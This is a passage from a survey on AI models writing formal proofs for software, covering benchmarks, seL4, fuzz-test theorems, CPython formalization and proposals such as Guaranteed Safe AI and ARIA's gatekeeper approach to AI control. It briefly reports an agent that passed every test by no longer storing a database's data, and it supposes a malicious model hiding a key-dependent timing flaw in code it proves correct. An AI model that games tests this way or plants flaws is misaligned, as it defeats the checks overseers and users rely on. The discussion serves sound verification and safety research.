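The runtime matters even when the proof avoids compiled code. AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a compression library in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte returns the original. That theorem alone would also hold if both functions returned their input unchanged. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes how a researcher had Claude fuzz the library over 105 million runs. Claude found no memory errors in the library's own code, but found two bugs that the proofs did not cover.

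One bug was in Lean's runtime, which adds 24 bytes to the size of an array when it reserves memory. For a size close to 2^64, the sum wraps around to a small number, so the runtime reserves about 23 bytes and then writes far more. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this. The other bug was in lean-zip's code for reading ZIP headers, which nobody had verified. That code used the size stated in the file without checking it, and could run out of memory and crash.

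### How to test a specification

Mutation testing changes a program, for example by replacing a plus with a minus, and then runs the verifier against the original specification. If the changed program still verifies, the specification may be too weak. In *MutDafny*, Amaral and Mendes (2025) built a tool that makes 40 kinds of change and ran it on 794 Dafny programs. They examined some of the changed programs that still verified by hand and found five weak specifications, about one for every 241 lines of code.

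The manual step was necessary because some changes to a program don't affect what it does. Silva and colleagues automate this step by running the original and changed programs on generated inputs. If both programs verify but give different outputs for some permitted input, the specification is certainly weak.

To prove that a specification is strong, they have Dafny reason about two calls to the same method with the same input. Dafny can use only the method's contract, so it has to prove that the postcondition Q leaves no choice of output:

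```
for every permitted input x and all outputs y1, y2:
    Q(x, y1) and Q(x, y2) implies y1 = y2
```

This proof fails for the sorting specification that requires only order, because [] and [3, 5] are both acceptable outputs for [5, 3]. If the specification also requires the output to keep the same elements, only [3, 5] is acceptable. Together, this proof and the mutation test settled 91% of the 3,910 methods automatically, and most of those had weak specifications.

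Testing with random inputs takes fewer resources but misses many flaws. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* cites an earlier study that tested CLEVER's specifications this way and flagged 18 entries, 16 of them for weak postconditions, whereas the audit found 80 flawed specifications. *Evaluating LLM driven User Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2024) proposes using a verifier to check specifications symbolically against known test cases. The results agreed closely with human labels and exposed mistakes in them.

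A prover can look for errors by trying to prove the negation of a theorem, as Aristotle did on Verina. This can reveal that a specification requires something the program doesn't do. It can't reveal that a specification is too weak, because a correct program still satisfies it.

If a trusted program for the task already exists, a tool can run it and the formal model on the same inputs and compare the results. Tolmach and Klaus recommend this as a low-effort way to find translation errors. Matching results don't prove that the two always agree, and a model made to match the trusted program will reproduce its mistakes.

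Models can review specifications too. Claude Code's runs had marked 81 CLEVER entries as flawed, including one with a faulty helper function, and GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 between them flagged 77 of those. But in that audit the models had to attempt a proof and justify their objections. Models that only read and judged specifications missed 26% of the failures that *Verus-SpecGym*'s own evaluator caught.

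People also misjudge specifications. In one human-labeled benchmark that Silva and colleagues checked, 19 of the 20 wrong labels marked a weak specification as strong. VeriBench still requires a person to approve every task. Its reviewers most often reject theorems that duplicate each other or would hold for any program.

Tools can increasingly find a specification's weak postconditions, contradictions and mismatches with the program, but someone still has to decide what the program is for. Fedorin (2026) argues in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* that this decision isn't purely technical, because it usually depends on something outside the program. One CLEVER problem requires a function that checks dates in the format mm-dd-yyyy, but the problem doesn't state whether 3-7-2026 is acceptable. A model can write a precise specification for either answer and prove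 a program correct against it, but only the person who wants the program can choose between them.

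## From single functions to real software

Most of the programs discussed so far fit on a page or two, and the model gets everything the proof depends on. A function in an operating system, by contrast, calls other modules, shares memory with them and may run at the same time as other code. Its specification can be far longer than its body, and developers will probably change both later.

Calls to other modules cause the least trouble, because the verifier needs only the called function's contract. But that contract must state every fact its callers need. If it omits one, as the postcondition of `Abs` did in the first section, the omission may go unnoticed until someone tries to prove a function several modules away.

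When functions share memory, a contract must also state what its function does not change. For example, an operating system's page table maps each program's memory addresses to physical memory. A function that changes one entry must guarantee that the others stay the same, or its callers can no longer rely on anything they had proved about those entries.

Hoare's rules assume that nothing else changes a variable between one statement and the next, and concurrency breaks that assumption. If two threads each add one to a counter that holds 5, both can read the 5 before either writes, and the counter ends at 6 instead of 7. Although each thread's code is correct on its own, the proof has to cover every order in which the threads' steps can interleave. A proof about an operating system may also have to cover interrupts and power failures. The Iris lemmas that Claude Code re-proved in Kan and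 colleagues' study are tools for proofs about concurrent programs.

### Proofs from verified Rust systems

Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues (2025) built *VeruSAGE-Bench* from 849 functions and lemmas in eight systems that people had already verified in Verus. The systems include an operating system, a memory allocator and a controller for Kubernetes, which manages programs on clusters of computers. For each task, they removed all proof annotations from the file and asked a model to prove one function. Verus assumed that the other functions in the file met their specifications.

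The average task has 498 lines of specification, compared with 8 to 25 in three earlier Verus benchmarks. Tasks from the Kubernetes controller average 2,037 lines, because a claim about one function can involve the state of the whole system. Loop invariants make up less than 2% of the proof text in these tasks, compared with 64% in VerusBench, one of the earlier benchmarks. Systems code has few loops, and its proofs rely more on induction and helper lemmas.

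Yang and colleagues compared two ways of running each model. One was a general coding agent, such as GitHub Copilot's, with a short prompt and access to Verus. The other was an agent they had designed for Verus, in which a planner chooses among more than 16 specialized procedures, for example for arithmetic or for statements about every element of a list. The table gives the share of tasks proved and the average cost per task:

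| Model | General coding agent | Agent designed for Verus |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 17%, $0.80 | 41%, $0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 50%, $1.30 | 56%, $0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64%, $6.70 | 58%, $1.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81%, $5.60 | 67%, $1.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94%, $13.70 | – |

The designed agent more than doubled o4-mini's score but lowered Sonnet 4.5's by 14 points. The planner may have supplied a strategy that o4-mini lacked and kept Sonnet from following a better one of its own. The designed agent also had to stop after 20 steps or 20 minutes, while the coding agent chose when to stop, so the limit may account for some of the difference. With Sonnet 4.5, the designed agent still cost only about a third as much per successful proof.

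Memorization doesn't explain the high scores. Opus 4.5 proved 93% of the 157 tasks from Atmosphere, an operating system that was not yet public when the experiments began. In an operating system project, models also completed 33 proofs that the human experts had not yet finished.

People had already written the code and specifications, so the 94% doesn't measure how much of a system Opus 4.5 could verify by itself. In 460 of the tasks, they had also chosen the helper lemmas, whose statements the model could see and use. When Yang and colleagues removed these statements, Opus 4.5's success rate on the 460 tasks fell from 92% to 87%, and Sonnet 4.5's fell from 71% to 57%. Finding the right intermediate claims in a large system was still hard for Opus 4.5, the best model of late 2025. For the Kubernetes controller, it proved only 41% of the tasks without lemmas, at an average of $96 each.

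### Issues in existing Python projects

Developers wrote the systems in VeruSAGE-Bench with verification in mind, but most software has no formal specification and calls unverified libraries. *SWE-Proof* deals with this by verifying only the code that a fix changes. It covers all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, whose fixes average 14 lines in two functions.

In one issue, the plotting library Matplotlib cut off part of a histogram because it computed the plot's bounds from a simplified set of points. The formal specification requires the tightest box around all the points, so every point must lie inside the box and each side must touch at least one point. The corrected code gets the points by calling an existing function, `sampledVertices`. Proving that function correct would also require proving everything it calls. The benchmark instead assumes as an axiom that, with simplification switched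 off, the function returns exactly the original points in order. A short Lean proof then shows that the loop over those points finds the required box.

If the axiom were false and the function dropped a point, the proof would still pass even though the histogram could be cut off. The system that builds the benchmark therefore runs the real function on random and hand-picked inputs to look for violations, though finding none doesn't prove the axiom true.

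Another gap between the proof and the software is that the verified loop is in Lean, while Matplotlib runs Python. The builder compares the two on at least 100,000 inputs, but for Lean a model must first translate the loop into Python, a step *SWE-Proof* describes as the weakest link in the guarantee. Nagini avoids this translation because it verifies Python, although the verified code may still differ from the code in the project.

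Even so, the formal specifications exposed errors that the projects' own tests missed. About a quarter of Claude Opus 4.8's patches that passed every hidden test were still wrong on some input. Models had more trouble writing such specifications. About half failed an audit, usually because they constrained only part of the required behavior.

### New proofs for seL4

By contrast, the seL4 kernel's developers have already written its specifications, their own tactics, and about 20,000 theorems and lemmas. A model can build on this large body of work but also has to learn it.

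*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes an example theorem about capabilities, the tokens that control what a program may access. The theorem is that if the seL4 kernel's memory contains no pointers to missing objects, swapping two capabilities doesn't create any. The human proof has three steps. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 recognized the setting but misused seL4's tactic for weakest preconditions or cited lemmas that don't exist, and several rounds of error messages didn't help.

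He and colleagues instead fine-tuned small models to predict one proof step at a time. A five-step proof provides five training examples, each pairing the current goals with the expert's next step. This gets more out of a limited number of proofs and shows the model the goals, which the proof text leaves out.

At each point in a new proof, the model suggests several steps and Isabelle tries them. If a step fails, the system uses fixed rules to try its lemmas with other tactics or replace a lemma with a similar one. Testing tools discard any resulting goal that has a counterexample, and the search continues from the most promising goal that remains. If the search gets stuck, Isabelle's automation, Sledgehammer, tries to finish the proof.

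The system proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4. An earlier project fine-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion parameters for the same task and proved 88 of 1,077 theorems (8.2%). Working with the new system reduced experts' proof-writing effort by 71.1% on average.

This is good evidence that a small amount of specialized training helps in a large, unusual codebase, but weaker evidence that general models can't do the job. In the seL4 example, the general models had a few rounds of repair but didn't run as coding agents that could search the project and copy from similar proofs. Claude Code proved all the Iris lemmas by working that way.

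### Large proofs in Dafny

Proofs can also become too big for the solver. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026) used Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 to verify 37 published algorithms, mostly on graphs. The files total more than 74,000 lines and contain 2,351 lemmas. The study leaves out memory management and other low-level details, so it tests Dafny on long proofs rather than on systems code.

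The largest file, at 9,731 lines, verifies the Hopcroft–Tarjan triconnectivity test, which checks whether removing two vertices can split a graph. The verification took 14 days, and Wesselink and colleagues know of no earlier machine-checked verification of this algorithm.

Claude first turned each paper into pseudocode and a contract. A person reviewed both, and a tool then locked the contract and every definition it used. Claude tested its proposed loop invariants in Python before attempting a proof.

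One of these tests looks for invariants that are true but too weak, as "the output is sorted" was for the sorting program in the second section. It alters states from real runs to find a state that satisfies the invariant but violates it after the next pass through the loop. This can save hours of work on a proof that cannot succeed. In seven cases where every technique for helping the solver had failed, the tests showed that the statements were false.

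When the statements were true, the usual problem was that Z3 had too many facts to process at once. It worked best to hide the definitions from the main method and prove each needed fact in a separate lemma with access to only the relevant definitions. For the Lengauer-Tarjan algorithm, which analyzes program flow, this eliminated 36 timeouts and reduced the solver's work by 93%. Hiding only some of the definitions often failed.

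Dafny can also check each assertion separately. This reduced the solver's work on one algorithm from 113.2 million to 5.2 million units, but on another algorithm the check ran out of memory. A proof obligation can also pass when checked alone but fail when Dafny checks the whole file. Such problems have little to do with whether the mathematical argument is right, and small benchmarks rarely expose them.

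Of the 37 algorithms, 19 took a day or less, measured from the first version of the specification to the first successful check. The longest took 123 days, including periods when work stopped until someone found a better technique. People still reviewed the specifications and stepped in when Claude's strategy wasn't working, but Claude wrote the detailed proofs.

### Fuzz tests turned into theorems

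The largest project so far avoided writing most specifications from scratch. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described work with the company Theorem on open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service. Each library already has small test programs that pass arbitrary bytes to it, and the fuzzer reports any crash.

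A fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of the inputs. There are about 1.8 × 10^19 inputs of just eight bytes, and running a million of them per second would take more than 500,000 years. Anthropic and Theorem replaced the search with a theorem for each test program, which in outline is:

```
for every input smaller than 64 MB:
    the compiled test program exits normally
```

Claude proved that 239 test programs in 123 libraries exit normally, meaning without crashes, memory-safety errors or failed assertions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The work took a few weeks.

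Nearly all of this work was in Rocq, not in Dafny, Verus or Lean. The theorems are about compiled code for RISC-V processors rather than the C source, so the compiler does not have to be trusted and existing programs can be verified without being rewritten. The proofs still depend on Rocq's kernel and on a model of how the processor and Linux behave.

According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. That is about 33 lines of proof per instruction. Each program includes the parts of the standard C library it uses, and its proof has to cover those parts too.

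If a program can crash, the theorem is false and can't be proved, so trying to prove it also reveals bugs. According to OpenNET, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and wrote fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parser. In these cases the proof applies to the corrected code, and anyone running the old version is still exposed.

The theorem is useful because it rules out crashes, but it is weak. A JSON parser that returned an empty result for every file could satisfy it, unless the test program contained an assertion about the result. For one piece of software, the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format, Claude proved the stronger claim that the code follows the published standard.

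The proofs also assume a single thread, a fixed amount of memory and a program with all its libraries built in, and they don't cover faulty hardware. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing specifications for the test programs Claude couldn't prove, so 239 is the number of successes, not a success rate.

### Programs on ordinary PCs

Most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors rather than RISC-V, usually with the GNU C library (glibc), which is much more complicated than the small C library in Anthropic's proofs. The security company Zellic and its partner V12 set out to verify x86 programs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) is their own account of their first result.

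With glibc, a simple C program executes about ten times as many distinct instructions before its own code starts as it does with the small library. Part of this startup code compares two strings. The small library does this in 14 RISC-V instructions with 4 jumps, while glibc, on the processor Zellic chose, uses a hand-optimized version with 316 instructions and 45 jumps.

The Lean proof covers one program from the moment Linux starts it until it exits, including reading input and reserving memory. The theorem allows the program to crash during glibc's startup, but any run that reaches the program's own code must end as specified. It assumes a particular processor and that Linux grants requests for memory. Zellic and V12 began in mid-September 2026 and published the proof at the end of October. They used general AI models with expert guidance, and much of the work went into a formal model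 of x86 that later proofs can reuse.

Other companies have started to verify existing software too. Harmonic's documentation describes work on C programs and hardware designs, which Keles (2026) cites in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* as a sign that verification startups are moving beyond mathematics. Keles is optimistic about the field but doesn't feel much more confident in a system just because its makers call it formally verified.

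### Two ways to formalize Python

One part of Anthropic and Theorem's project used Verus. Claude wrote an interpreter in Rust for a subset of Python and proved that it follows a formal description of how Python behaves. The proof shows that the interpreter behaves like Python only if that description is accurate, and Python has no complete formal definition. In practice, Python's behavior is defined by CPython, the C program that runs almost all Python code.

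Anthropic and Theorem therefore ran more than 1.7 million random programs in both interpreters. According to OpenNET, the results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the mismatches, perhaps 850 programs, were known edge cases. So Verus checks that the interpreter matches the description, but the evidence that the description matches CPython comes only from testing.

In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 translate CPython's C functions into Lean line by line. One function calculates how many numbers are in a range. For the range from 0 up to but not including 10 in steps of 3, it computes 1 + (10 − 1 − 0)/3 = 4 (the numbers 0, 3, 6 and 9). The Lean version also reproduces how C's unsigned integers wrap around when they get too large, since that could cause a bug.

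Each Lean copy of a CPython function had to match real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before an agent tried to prove anything about it, and a second agent then reviewed the work. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, about 16% of CPython, with 613,318 lines of Lean. The proofs are about the copies, so they would not catch a difference the tests missed. But the work led to 418 bug reports about CPython. Most are minor, though Andrews and Zhang estimate that about 55 of the bugs let ordinary Python code crash Python or corrupt its memory.

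### Keeping proofs up to date

A proof applies to one version of a program. If a programmer changes a function but keeps its contract, usually only that function's proof needs repair. Changing a contract, or an invariant that many functions share, can break proofs throughout the project.

Langley (2026) recounts in *We have proof automation now* that the seL4 team called the work of limiting such damage "proof engineering". It involves organizing proofs so that people can repair them with little effort. Langley argues that this may matter much less now, because any proof of the right statement will do and a model can write a new one. Replacing 100 broken proofs would cost about $1,400 at Opus 4.5's average in VeruSAGE-Bench.

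Proof structure still affects the checker's performance. Langley notes that a complicated proof can use enormous amounts of memory, and Wesselink and colleagues found that small changes in a Dafny file can noticeably affect how long Z3 takes. A model may therefore have to repair a proof even when its argument is still valid.

The developers of lean-zip, the compression library from the previous section, use its proof to make changes safer. AI agents repeatedly rewrote the code to make it faster, and after each change Lean rechecked that decompressing still returned the original data. *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) reports the project's own benchmark, in which lean-zip compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds and a Rust library took 5.77 seconds. Other libraries were faster, and lean-zip used more memory.

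A proof makes it safe for an agent to try risky optimizations only if the specification covers everything that matters. Lorica also describes an agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, yet the database passed every test. Requiring a proof that the data is preserved would have blocked this change, but someone would have had to think to include that requirement in the specification.

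For many changes, the old program can serve as the specification. If a programmer replaces a slow sorting method with a fast one, the new code should return the same results as the old. Theorem's *lf-lean* argues that much of the work on large codebases consists of such changes. Its tool takes a program in Rocq, generates a theorem that any correct translation into Lean must satisfy, and checks a model's translation against it. Nobody has to write the specification by hand. However, a new version that matches the old one keeps its bugs, and a new feature still needs a new specification.

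### Size, cost and human effort

The projects measure their work in different ways, so the table gives whatever figures are available for each. The first row is the original seL4 proof, for comparison.

| Case | Amount proved | Time or cost | People's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, by hand (Isabelle) | 8,700 lines of C, 200,000 of proof | About 20 person-years | Everything |
| seL4, He and colleagues (Isabelle) | Up to 77.6% of benchmark theorems | 71.1% less expert proof-writing | Theorems, libraries and remaining proofs |
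| VeruSAGE-Bench, Opus 4.5 (Verus) | 797 of 849 functions and lemmas | $13.65 and 15 minutes per task | Code, specifications and helper lemmas |
| Wesselink and colleagues (Dafny) | 37 algorithms, 74,000 lines in total | 1 to 123 days each | Reviewing contracts and guiding strategy |
| Anthropic and Theorem (mostly Rocq) | 239 test programs, 180 million lines of proof | A few weeks | Choosing the property to prove |
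| Leip (Lean) | One x86 program, from start to exit | About six weeks, including the x86 model | Expert guidance throughout |

Proof length is a poor measure of difficulty now that models write proofs. Anthropic and Theorem's proofs are about 900 times as long as seL4's, but most of them show only that a program doesn't crash. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires.

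The kind of human work matters more for anyone planning a project. In VeruSAGE-Bench, people had done most of the design before the model started. The fuzz tests could reuse one simple property for every library. Microsoft's work on SymCrypt, its cryptographic library, is closer to what most critical software would need. According to Lorica, AI helps construct the proofs in Lean, but experts are still responsible for the important specifications and assumptions.

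## Proposals to verify safety-critical and AI-written software

Several proposals rely on models continuing to make proofs easier to produce. Some involve proving properties of ordinary software, where the program and its specification are both formal objects. The more ambitious ones involve proving that an AI system can't cause certain harms in the physical world, which also requires a mathematical description of that world.

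### Proving software correct

Kleppmann forecast in December 2025 that AI would make verification mainstream. Developers would state the properties they want, and a model would write the code and the proof. Nobody would need to read the code, just as few people now read a compiler's output. He thinks the last obstacle may be convincing engineers that the method has become practical. But he notes that users bear much of the cost of bugs, so developers have less reason to pay for even a cheap proof.

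*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) gives a more detailed plan. It would start with software that everything else relies on, such as cryptography, storage engines, parsers and compilers. An open community would first verify existing code in Lean and later rebuild it in that language. The specification could often be a simple, slow program that people can see is correct, and a model would prove that a faster version gives the same results. For the database SQLite, one theorem would state that a crash during a write can't corrupt the data. Companies have begun work on parts of such a software stack. Fonseca, in *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, lists one that is formalizing NVIDIA's language for graphics processors and another that has announced proofs for seven WebAssembly tools.

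De Moura points out that a general version of Claude, with no special training for proofs, verified the compression library lean-zip. He concludes that verification platforms now limit progress more than AI ability does, though as Lean's creator he has a stake in that conclusion. He also argues that a model can't learn from solvers that return only pass or fail. But Dafny also lists the obligations it couldn't prove, and Ma and colleagues made good use of that list in their partial-credit reward. De Moura's other complaint, that solver-based proofs can break after small changes, is better founded.

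*You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, by the formal-methods company Galois, proposes making critical systems more secure by proving that they keep programs' memory separate, control access correctly and protect cryptographic secrets. Galois would begin with benchmarks that show which verification skills improve as general models grow and which need extra tools or training.

### Proving AI systems safe

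*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes running powerful AI only as proof-carrying code, which comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification. People would control the specification, and AI would write the code and proof. Secure hardware would check the proof and block any code without one. The same method would protect DNA synthesizers, drones and nuclear weapons. Since neural networks are too messy to verify, Tegmark and Omohundro hope that AI tools can extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code.

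They argue that nothing weaker than proof is safe. A computer has finitely many states, so either there is a proof that it never reaches a forbidden state or some sequence of inputs leads there, which a capable enough attacker might find. The argument works for a formal model of a computer, but the proof could be too long for anyone to find, and a real machine can fail in ways the model leaves out.

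*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a broader family of methods. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces either a proof that the system meets the specification or a bound on the probability that it fails. Developers of systems above some level of risk would have to supply this evidence, and society would decide how much risk to accept.

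In one proposed example, a language model translates a C program into Rust. The specification requires the Rust version to behave like the original and to avoid certain kinds of vulnerability. The world model only has to describe the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. For a self-driving car, the world model would have to describe traffic scenarios. In situations outside those scenarios, a backup system would enforce a smaller set of safety rules.

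Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10. Fuzzing reaches level 4 or 5, and strong guarantees begin at level 8. To make proofs at that level practical, they suggest a narrow AI trained only on mathematics and computer science, which could act only by adding facts to a formal library. It would know so little about the world that it would have few ways to seek power.

The best provers of 2026 are general models that work as agents. A checker can still reject their bad proofs, but a narrow AI would have offered extra protection because it would have known less.

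### ARIA's change of course

Dalrymple led the £59 million Safeguarded AI project at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. The project included a competition to fund a team that would train specialized AI models to use its verification tools. ARIA cancelled the competition in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he would probably have chosen no winner, because he expected general models to gain many of the same abilities soon.

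Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the project's May 2026 plan, reports that ARIA moved the £18 million meant for fine-tuning into tools. Dalrymple's forecast was not an experimental result, but general models' later results on VeriContest and other benchmarks support it. ARIA hopes that AI companies will train on its open-source tools, so its work may also improve general models.

The original plan also aimed to build political agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". Ammann, who now directs the project, considers timely international agreement less likely. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of work on physical systems. It explains on its *Safeguarded AI* page that AI advanced faster than projected, disproving the assumption that high-risk, dual-use AI might not become openly available.

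The project now concentrates on tools and cybersecurity, and it ends in late 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for proposals, offers to fund three to six teams to build and verify security-critical components. In each eight-week cycle, a team builds and proves for six weeks, an independent team attacks the result for a week, and the last week is spent reviewing the attacks and choosing the next target. The attacks are meant to expose threats the specification omits and assumptions that fail in practice, which a proof can't reveal.

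The first teams were due to start in September 2026. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives 30 November as the decision date for the next round of applicants, so it is too early to judge the results.

### Attacks and proofs from the same models

A general model that can prove properties of a program can usually also look for its bugs, and large-scale bug-finding came before large-scale proof. By March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, according to ARIA. Claude Mythos Preview then found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Galois reports that Mozilla used Mythos and other models to fix 423 Firefox security bugs in a month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Anthropic and Theorem did not announce their proofs for 123 libraries until October.

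Attacks probably take less effort now too, although none of the proposals compares the effort of attacking and defending the same program. Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) says Anthropic's models found many of the bugs they discovered through a short script. It prompted the model to read each file, look for something exploitable and check that it worked, with a little guidance from experts. An attacker doesn't need a specification and may need only one bug, while a defender has to rule out every bug of a given kind and then get the corrected program into use. Ammann notes that many known fixes have not yet been installed.

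Next year's model might find bugs that this year's model missed, but a proof holds against any attacker, as long as the specification and trusted base are right. ARIA therefore argues that defenders can eventually gain the advantage against "pure cyber" attacks, which consist only of sending data to a machine. Such an attack needs an input that drives the code into a state its designers didn't intend, and a proof can show that no such input exists.

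From 2012 to 2017, DARPA, the US defense research agency, ran a program in which expert attackers failed to break verified flight-control software, including software for a crewed helicopter. However, ARIA estimates that pure cyber attacks cause only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. Much of the rest involves phishing, other deception or compromised suppliers, which proofs about code don't prevent.

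Attackers and defenders both rely on general models, so a new release can help attackers immediately, while defenders benefit only after they finish and install the verified software. This is a reason to give defenders early access to new models and to start by verifying shared components, such as operating systems and compilers, where one update can protect thousands of systems.

### What an independent checker settles

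An untrusted model can write proofs because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Bad guesses waste computing time, but a sound checker rejects them. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for the proof language Metamath that has only 300 lines of Python and takes time proportional to the proof's length. If each step of a proof offers two choices, there are 2^40, or about a trillion, possible 40-step proofs, but the checker reads only the one it receives. If the problem splits into two 20-step lemmas, the search covers only 2^20 + 2^20, or about two million, candidates.

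De Moura argues that the checker should come from someone other than the AI's maker, since a company that supplied both would have a conflict of interest. In *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026), he says that two of Lean's checkers are now verified and a third is coming. This should make bugs like those in Lean's kernel less likely, though people still have to trust whatever verified the checkers.

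A malicious or careless model could still leave a flaw in behavior the specification doesn't cover. De Moura gives the example of a rewritten encryption library that passes every test but takes slightly longer with some secret keys than with others, which could let an attacker work out the key. A proof that the library encrypts and decrypts correctly would still succeed. To expose the flaw, the specification has to require that the running time doesn't depend on the key.

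People who receive a proof also need to know that it applies to the program they are running, which Ammann lists among the project's open problems. According to ARIA's call, speed from AI "does not require trust in AI". That is true of finding proofs, but less so when models help write the specifications. Ammann acknowledges that the benefit still depends on how reliable and well aligned the models are.

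### Software without a specification

Security auditors often lack a precise property to prove. Least Authority's *The Growing Use of Formal Verification in Software Security Audits* (2026) reports that some clients have no full specification and that their code changes frequently. Several unverified compilers may also separate the source code from the version a proof covers. In audits lasting a few weeks, the company therefore uses tools such as Lean to find suspicious cases for people to examine and avoids promising that a system is secure.

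The best reply is that some useful specifications need little agreement, such as a requirement that a library never crash or that a new version behave like the old one. Kleppmann adds that writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof by hand. But these replies don't help much with new features or security policies.

### Physical and social harms

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbols and can't guarantee what happens in the physical world. Engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but the proof covered only the program's internal behavior, not a faulty transistor or the landing itself. Dickson cites one analysis that attributes only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software.

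Biological harm is even harder to model. Dickson notes that a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. For misinformation, a true statement can mislead out of context, so a specification would have to define "misleading", and a world model would have to predict who might see the statement and how they would use it.

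In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds makes a related objection to Dalrymple and colleagues' approach, arguing that a proof that relies on a world model only moves the problem to showing that the model is accurate.

Supporters reply that their proposal is more modest. Martinez Suñe points out that a specification can limit the probability of harm, so the approach doesn't require a failure rate of zero. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens. A machine could enforce this by comparing each order with a list of dangerous sequences, but the proof wouldn't cover new pathogens that aren't on the list. Using probabilities also doesn't answer Hatfield-Dodds's objection, because a probability calculated from a bad world model can be wrong.

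Ammann's current plan includes monitoring systems while they run, to detect when reality no longer matches the world model. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the approach's supporters, likes monitoring but objects that it would be pointless if there were a real guarantee. Monitoring makes sense if the guarantee holds only when the world model is accurate, but then the term "guaranteed safe" overstates the guarantee.

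The disagreement is smaller for software. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified programs, although he doesn't think such programs can match machine learning at everything or replace other work on AI safety. The objection about physical harm is weakest in cybersecurity, because most of what a proof has to describe there is code, although ARIA had other reasons for concentrating on that area.

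### The amount of old code

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* estimates how much existing code people could verify. Limited data suggest that the effort grows with the square of a program's size. Specifications grow in proportion to the code, proofs grow with the square of the specification, and effort grows in proportion to the proof. If a reference program with L lines took P person-years, a program with n lines would take

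```
P × (n / L)²
```

seL4 has 10,000 lines of code and took 20 person-years to verify. If the effort grows with the square of program size, a 100,000-line program would take 2,000 person-years, or 200 if AI made the work ten times faster. Linux, with about 40 million lines, would take 320 million person-years without that speedup.

The formula is only a rough guide, and the expected speed-up of three to ten times already looks low beside the CertiRocq proof, which an AI agent completed in days instead of months. The effort also depends on how well a system divides into parts. If a program of 100,000 lines consisted of ten separate modules, each as hard to verify as seL4, verifying it would take 200 person-years even without AI. De Moura expects verified components to combine in this way, but they need clear contracts, which old code often lacks.

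Some old languages also lack the formal definition needed to prove that a translated program does the same thing as the original. Banks and governments still use COBOL, which has many incompatible versions, and an attempt to define it formally in the 1990s covered only 40% of the language.

Verifying a program doesn't ensure that people will use it. Researchers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified implementation of the protocol that secures web traffic, but few developers have adopted it, partly because they would have to rewrite their applications to work with it.

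Protecting old systems without changing them may be more practical. Dalrymple's leading idea for ARIA in 2025 was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now use the internet to send data that once traveled on dedicated wires. An operator could put the firewall in front of equipment that nobody expects to verify. The firewall would keep many attackers out, but it wouldn't fix bugs that an authorized connection could trigger.

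### Certification rules

Aviation already has rules for using formal proofs. DO-178C, published in 2011, is the main standard for software in civil aircraft, and its supplement DO-333 covers formal methods. Together they allow a manufacturer to use proofs in place of some reviews and tests. The manufacturer must show that the method is sound, meaning that it never reports a property as proved when it might be false, and must justify the proof's assumptions. If the proof is about source code, the manufacturer must also show that the result holds for the compiled program. The manufacturer must still run some tests on the actual hardware.

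These rules predate language models that can write proofs, but they seem compatible with their use. A tool generally must be qualified, meaning formally demonstrated to be fit for its purpose, when it replaces a required step and nobody checks its output. If a checker such as Lean's kernel or Z3 examines every proof, the checker would need to be qualified, but the model that wrote the proofs probably wouldn't. This again favors a small checker.

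De Moura suggests that verified code generation could cut certification from years to weeks. This seems optimistic for aircraft, because even with a faster proof, the manufacturer still has to show that the requirements are right and trace each one through to the code.

It isn't clear that any regulator has accepted an AI-written proof as evidence for certification. ARIA has funded work on such proofs. Its funding can help teams produce evidence, but regulators would still have to decide whether to accept it.

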